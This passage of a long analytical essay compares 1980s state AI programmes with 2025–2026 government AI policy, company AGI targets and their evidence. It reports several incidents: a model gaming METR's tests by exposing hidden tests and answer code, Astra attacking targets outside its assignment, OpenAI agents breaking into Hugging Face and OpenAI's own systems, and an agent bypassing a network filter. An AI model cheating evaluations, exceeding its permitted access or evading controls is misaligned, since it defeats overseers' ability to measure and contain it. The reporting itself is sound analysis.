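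If the NSA's testers found on the twentieth day that the model could break into power stations, they could warn the company and start repairing the stations. The order doesn't let them block the release, and one clause rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licences. Companies can also decline to take part. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the definition would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

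On 29 September the administration went further, though still by agreement, when Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, run an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for fixing the problems the others find.

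Of the accord's terms, the outside auditor adds most to current practice, because developers have largely tested their own models until now. But each company works with its own auditor, and the accord includes no common test or government-appointed examiner. The strictest auditor and the most lenient could therefore both certify that a company had complied. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) called the agreement voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

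On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. He adopted the name before defining it, much as Japan's planners had done with "fifth generation".

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. In a post that ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces, Trump gave the force the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

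Clayton is a lawyer with no background in technology who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Robert Kahn of DARPA and Kazuhiro Fuchi of ICOT were specialists who chose the technical direction of their programmes, but Clayton's force doesn't have to make that choice. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force isn't a research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* adds that the administration does not present it as a regulator. Its first task is a report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

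The force does have links to people with legal powers. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department can both take companies to court. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its main jobs as coordinating prosecutions for misuse of AI and protecting American technology from foreign states and criminals. It also took over a task force that the department had created in January 2026 to challenge state laws on AI. So for now, federal lawyers have clearer instructions for challenging state AI laws than for stopping a company from releasing a model.

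### Japan's second attempt

Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI research and use in May 2025. The law created a headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, to draw up a basic plan. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but the law contains no fines for ignoring that guidance.

The cabinet approved the basic plan in December 2025. It mainly aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and it sets no date for AGI. The new plan focuses much more on catching up than the 1981 committee did. A survey in the communications ministry's 2025 white paper found that about 27 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69 per cent in the United States and 81 per cent in China. This is good evidence that Japan lags in using AI, but it doesn't show whether a Japanese-built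 model would change that.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, MITI's successor, budgeted about 387 billion yen for domestic AI models, data and AI for robots in fiscal 2026. That is about seven times what MITI spent on the entire Fifth Generation project, before adjusting for inflation, although it covers more kinds of work. Japanese newspapers also reported in December 2025 that the ministry planned about 1 trillion yen of support over five years for a new company that would build a large domestic model.

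Companies choose the technical methods this time. Under the GENIAC programme, which began in 2024, the ministry helps Japanese developers pay for computing time, and each trains its own model. If one approach fails, the others continue. ICOT lacked this protection because it built everything on one logic language. The reported new company would bring back some of the old risk by giving most of the money to a single team, but that team would probably use methods and processors that other developers also use.

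Japanese officials have written about the Fifth Generation project, mostly as history. The communications ministry's 2016 white paper places it in the second of three AI booms and explains that computers of the time couldn't gather the information they needed, so people had to describe all of it for them. MYCIN's builders and DARPA's contractors ran into the same problem with hand-written knowledge. There is reason to expect the new effort to avoid this problem, because language models learn from text that people have already written.

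### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's main contribution has been to test leading companies' models, often before release. The AI Security Institute does this work. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, renamed it in February 2025, and gives it about £66 million a year. Alvey's public budget averaged £40 million a year in the 1980s, which is considerably more in today's money, but Alvey spent it on developing technology.

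In December 2025 the institute reported that AI models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. The planners of 1981 had no such record of how well machines did useful tasks. But the institute tests only selected tasks, and a model that does well in a test may do worse in a real company's network. The institute also can't order a company to hold back a model, and it depends on companies' cooperation for early access to models.

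The European Union has the strongest formal powers over the companies. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the act, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The threshold has much the same weakness as LIPS, because it counts operations but does not measure what a model can do with them.

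In May 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the EU expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, having once expected this around 2050. That November a group of scientists asked her in an open letter to withdraw the statement, arguing that it relied on claims by technology executives. Governments now get many of their forecasts from companies that are raising money, whereas JIPDEC's planners made their own in 1981.

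China has set targets with dates, mostly for the adoption of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The state has put about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, into a national AI investment fund, but companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build the models. Chinese authorities can stop a product more easily than American officials can, because companies must pass a security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public.

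### Rivalry as an argument for budgets

American officials use China today much as some of their predecessors used Japan. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." Trump has argued that a slowdown could hand Chinese companies an advantage. The Action Plan's claim about the largest ecosystem assumes, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning about Japan did, that whoever leads will stay ahead. Neither the 1983 warning nor the White House's 2025 plan gave much evidence for this.

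China is a stronger rival than Japan was. ICOT was small, and its language and machines were unlike anyone else's, so even a complete success might not have given Japanese companies much to sell. Chinese companies use the same basic methods as American ones and compete for the same customers. Chinese leaders have also said they want to lead in AI. But their published targets mostly concern how widely people use AI. This suggests that China isn't sprinting to AGI, though a government could pursue AGI without announcing it.

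The people who advise the government have interests of their own, as Feigenbaum did. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, advises Trump on AI, and his company sells the chips the US would need for an AI race. His advice may still be right, but the government needs independent evidence about China for the same reason it did about Japan.

The argument has had different results, however. Congress approved Strategic Computing in 1983 but did not fund the commission's AGI programme. In 2026 both chambers rejected the request for the Energy Department's new AI office, although the order that created Genesis opens by describing a global race. The argument has worked better for removing rules and speeding up permits, which cost the Treasury little, and for resisting new regulation. The Defense Department's $1.3 billion for Genesis would be a partial exception if Congress provides it.

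One likely reason is that AI companies already have the money. In 1983, universities and computer firms couldn't easily pay for large parallel computers or AI research themselves. Today's AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so a few billion from Congress would hardly change their pace, but a delayed permit or a shortage of electricity could slow them down.

### From builder to buyer

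Of the three countries, Japan best fits the description of a state that used to build AI and now buys and regulates it, because MITI paid for ICOT's research and owned the results. In the United States, DARPA was always a buyer, and Britain's Alvey Programme only shared companies' costs. The commission's plan for an AGI programme would have been closer to DARPA's methods than to MITI's.

Governments still provide some of the computers and data for AI. The Genesis platform runs partly on US government supercomputers and uses data that only the government holds, and Japan and the EU are helping to pay for computers for their own developers. In early 2025 the European Commission announced 20 billion euros for up to five very large AI computing centres. Developers can use these machines for whatever they choose, whereas ESPRIT, the European programme of 1984, funded research.

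The larger change is that governments can now learn less about the work. MITI's officials could visit ICOT and see every part of the system. Under the June 2026 order, the US government may get up to 30 days with a new model if the company that built it agrees.

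## Companies' dated AGI targets and the evidence behind them

OpenAI has published the most specific dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that it might totally fail to meet these goals. He also described plans for about $1.4 trillion of computing (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). That is more than 3,000 times what MITI spent on the Fifth Generation project.

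OpenAI's dates are for automating AI research, not for AGI. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The two goals are related because an AI that could do AI research might help build a better AI, which could then build an even better one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic gave its date in March 2025, in advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan. Google DeepMind gave one a month later, in a paper on AGI safety.

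| Company | Statement | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research intern by September 2026 | Carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
| OpenAI | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Advances deep learning and AI safety research under human supervision |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields, uses a computer as an office worker does, and works alone for hours, days or weeks |
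| Google DeepMind | AGI plausible by 2030 | Matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks |

Anthropic and DeepMind have made forecasts, though DeepMind's commits it to very little. OpenAI has set goals, and the target date for the first has already arrived.

### The research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern in the same post, without setting a required success rate or a limit on human help. Under this definition, an intern could be an agent (an AI program that works through a task in many steps) that finishes only two of ten jobs that would each take a researcher three days, after a person has corrected it several times. It could also be an agent that finishes nine of the ten alone.

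OpenAI did publish data that allow a partial judgement. From January to July, its agents got better at the tasks researchers gave them, at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out the uncertain cases.

According to the post, by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on the agents, at the company's public prices. Together, the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing supply had also grown. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research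 priorities.

OpenAI has probably built something useful that fits its own loose description. But all the evidence is self-reported, and the company warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has produced the best-known independent measure. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. It then fits a curve for each model that relates task length to the chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

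Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in early 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success and about 4 hours at 80 per cent. A curve through those two points halves the odds of success each time the task doubles in length:

| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
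| 64 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 1 to 10 | 9% |

The last two rows extend the curve past anything METR could measure, so they only illustrate the method.

OpenAI's 2028 target looks reasonable if the horizon doubles about every four months, but doubtful if it doubles about every seven. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months, and recent estimates are nearer four. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, by March 2028 at the faster rate, and about 170 hours, or one working month, at the slower rate.

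The measurements are least certain for the best models. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In March Ajeya Cotra of METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks.

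Models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding programs in its trial submissions. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published summary, which limits its independence.

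METR published a harder set of tests on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. The new tests include longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR to use, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

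A likely reason is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but a researcher who picks a new direction may wait a year to find out whether it was a good one. An automated researcher would need to be good at both solving checkable problems and choosing directions.

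### Anthropic's measurements of its own research

Anthropic has no public date for an automated researcher, but it measures how much of its research Claude, its AI model, already does. In September 2026 it introduced an index that uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

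By this measure Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work reached AL5, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported. Anthropic built the index in four steps, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology site:

1. It took a sample of about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, staff messages and other documents.
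2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work in each category.
4. A separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level.

Anthropic's model therefore rated its own contribution. The company may have checked the ratings carefully, but a model that overrates AI work would raise the index even if the research had not changed. The index also measures who does the work, not how quickly the field advances.

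Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview employees between 12 August and 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have since argued that higher spending on computing and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

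METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence any outside group has published about AI speeding up AI research, but readers can't check much of it. METR discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers go faster. METR also noted that the index of model ability behind its estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain.

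Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, some said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's staff surveys in May, when METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its findings on automated research.

Part of the gap between reported gains and the speedup of whole projects is arithmetic. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours of a 100-hour project writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 4 hours, but the other 60 hours of work remain, so the project takes 64 hours and is only about 1.6 times faster. The researcher can truthfully report a tenfold gain on the coding. Anthropic reported that Mythos had made its employees four times as productive. In response, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made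 Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar figure, a low-confidence guess of 1.55 times.

### Government tests and paying customers

Britain's AI Security Institute designs and runs its own tests. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months. In September it reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safety filters switched off. In a simulated network, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are good evidence that models are getting better at hacking and do not always stay within their instructions, but they are weak evidence of whether models can choose a research question.

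Revenue is harder to fake. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about fifteenfold over the two years. Early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. The Fifth Generation planners had no comparable evidence in 1981.

Revenue shows that AI is useful, which was the point on which ICOT's reviewers were most disappointed, but it doesn't measure how near AGI is. Customers pay for the work AI does now, such as writing code and answering questions, and they would go on paying even if it never became able to do a researcher's job.

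### Whether today's measures track the promised ability

The trends that Japan's planners relied on in 1981 broadly held, but they did not lead to computers that could translate and converse, because nobody had shown that faster inference would produce these abilities.

Today's measures are closer to the goal. METR's tasks include work that AI researchers do, and models have improved at them for years. A trend in completed tasks is much better evidence about future tasks than a trend in transistors. But these tasks are defined in advance and have answers a computer can check, whereas in research people must decide what to do.

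Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, thinks this gap is large and growing. In November 2026 Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use by their own staff. He worked out the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time:

- about 9 minutes at Google
- about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised its figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools

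Extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure, which makes them roughly nine hours.

Some of that difference comes from whose working time is measured. METR uses the times of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times describe specialists, this could explain a factor of ten in the 33-fold gap and leave only about a threefold difference. Steady growth would close that quickly, and even the full gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months.

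Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, waiting won't close the gap. The slowdown needs confirming, because four months is a short record and OpenAI had changed its method of measurement by November. Still, it is the evidence from 2026 that bears most directly on the March 2028 target, and other companies could settle much of the question by publishing the same figures.

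*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that existing evidence was insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and that the public depended almost entirely on patchy information that companies released voluntarily.

### Who can stop the work

The governments of the 1980s could stop their programmes by withholding money. Today's companies mostly rely on safety rules that they wrote themselves.

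OpenAI applied its safety rules in the summer of 2026. During a test of hacking skills in July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August early evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework, and the company confined Astra to more secure research environments.

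OpenAI reported that in the following week the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved to other models, whose share rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. The controls slowed one model but barely reduced the total computing in the training work OpenAI analysed. By contrast, ICOT had no other work to move money to when the Japanese government halved its budget in 1992.

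A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Safety concerns also led OpenAI to drop the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. So the rules have had some effect and have cost OpenAI money.

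Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Based on METR's October assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it looked for dramatic acceleration but did not set out to check whether Anthropic was complying with its thresholds. METR also had no power to order a halt. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer stop if a competitor was close behind, according to reports in Semafor and Transformer.

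In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic had asked for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI work. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a wider slowdown. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that, in response, Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies could pace themselves safely, and President Trump rejected new rules and dismissed the fears as a hoax.

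Investors and customers can withhold money from a company that misses its goals, much as Japan's finance officials could, but they have no particular reason to stop one that is meeting them in a dangerous way. Fast revenue growth makes it easier to raise money whether or not AGI is near. MITI's yearly reviews were poor at finding technical mistakes, but the officials who conducted them did not profit from the project's success.

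### The spread of forecasts

Forecasts for similar-sounding goals now differ by two decades:

- **AI Futures Project.** This group's *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, had AI completing software tasks that take people months by about now, and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts. In April 2026 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.
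- **Metaculus.** On this public forecasting site, the community's estimate in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.
- **Forecasting Research Institute.** In June 2026 this research group published a survey in which the median expert gave 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

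Much of the spread in AGI dates comes from differing definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Metaculus's earlier date is for a system that passes a short list of tests. Two forecasters could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give AGI dates 20 years apart.

Forecasts differ in what they measure as well as in their definitions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted METR's assessment as putting Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam, using figures from the same industry in the same month, found the *AI 2027* scenario too high by more than a hundredfold. Mowshowitz was looking at how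 quickly a company's models improve, and Naam at how much work its researchers can hand over to AI. Both could be right for now, but if AI is doubling the speed of research, the amount of work researchers can hand over should soon start to catch up.

When Astra was launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, disputed that Astra was AGI. He has argued for years that such models handle unfamiliar situations unreliably. Critics made the same complaint about expert systems, and they were right. The objection is weaker now because today's models work across many subjects, but the score OpenAI publicised shows why critics still raise it. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a set of unfamiliar puzzles with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing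 its memory, and 62.7 per cent with the standard software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### The argument from past failure

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made predictions about thinking machines in 1958 that proved wrong, and the three programmes of the 1980s missed their main goals. A sceptic can reasonably say that these failures are a reason to put less trust in people who now confidently give dates for AGI.

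In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, found that hype about human-level AI was greatest from 1956 to about 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate even that hype when they retell it. After 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as likely to come soon, partly because they had learned from the earlier disappointments. He thought the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful expert systems.

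His findings weaken the simplest argument for dismissing new AGI forecasts, which is that experts have promised AGI every decade and failed every time. JIPDEC never gave a date for a machine equal to a person, so the Fifth Generation project can't count as a failed AGI forecast. The sceptic can answer that this is more reason for doubt, because the planners missed easier goals than the ones companies have now set. That answer has some force, but it assumes that the methods of 1981 and 2026 share the same weakness. People wrote the knowledge in the 1980s programs by hand, whereas today's models learn it from data.

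Another reply is that many recent forecasts have been too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best 50 per cent time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. However, these errors were mostly about benchmarks, and the planners of the 1980s were fairly good at predicting the numbers they measured. A sceptic can accept that benchmark forecasts have been too cautious and still doubt that progress on benchmarks will lead to an automated researcher.

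### How much one failure should count

The worked example below shows how much the record of the 1980s should change someone's opinion. Its numbers are illustrative, and readers can replace them.

Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the trends AI planners measure usually lead to the ability they promise. Suppose also that a programme misses its main goal 95 per cent of the time if the trends don't usually lead there, and half the time even if they do, because of bad management or lack of money.

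1. Before looking at any past programme, the chance that a new one succeeds is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 27.5 per cent.
2. The Fifth Generation project missed its main goals. The chance of that was 0.5 if the trends lead there and 0.95 if they don't.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the trends lead there falls from 50 per cent to (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 34 per cent.
4. The chance that the next programme succeeds is now 0.34 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.05, or about 21 per cent.

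One failure therefore lowers the chance of success by about a quarter, from 27.5 to 21 per cent. The drop is no larger because failure was the likely result either way. It would be much larger if sound programmes almost never failed, but few people who have worked on large research projects would assume that.

The result also depends on how many failures there were and how similar the two periods are:

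| Assumption | Chance that a new programme succeeds |
|---|---|
| No past programme considered | 28% |
| One failure, fully relevant | 21% |
| Three failures, independent and fully relevant | 11% |
| One failure, 30 per cent likely to be relevant | 25% |

The third row overstates the case. The American and British programmes copied parts of the Japanese one, and all three used hand-written knowledge, so they are closer to one failure than to three. To allow for the change in methods, the fourth row uses only a 30 per cent chance that the trends of 1981 and 2026 succeed or fail for the same reason, and keeps the starting figure if they do not.

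An observation about twice as likely if the trends lead there as if they don't would be enough to reverse an update of this size. OpenAI's announcement about its intern probably doesn't qualify, because the company wrote its own definition and might well have announced success in either case. If the slow growth continued, Naam's figures would be evidence against the trends leading there. An independent test in which AI systems picked their own research questions and produced results that specialists wanted to use would be much stronger evidence than either. METR's first attempt at something similar, in November, produced no AI-designed evaluation that its staff could use.
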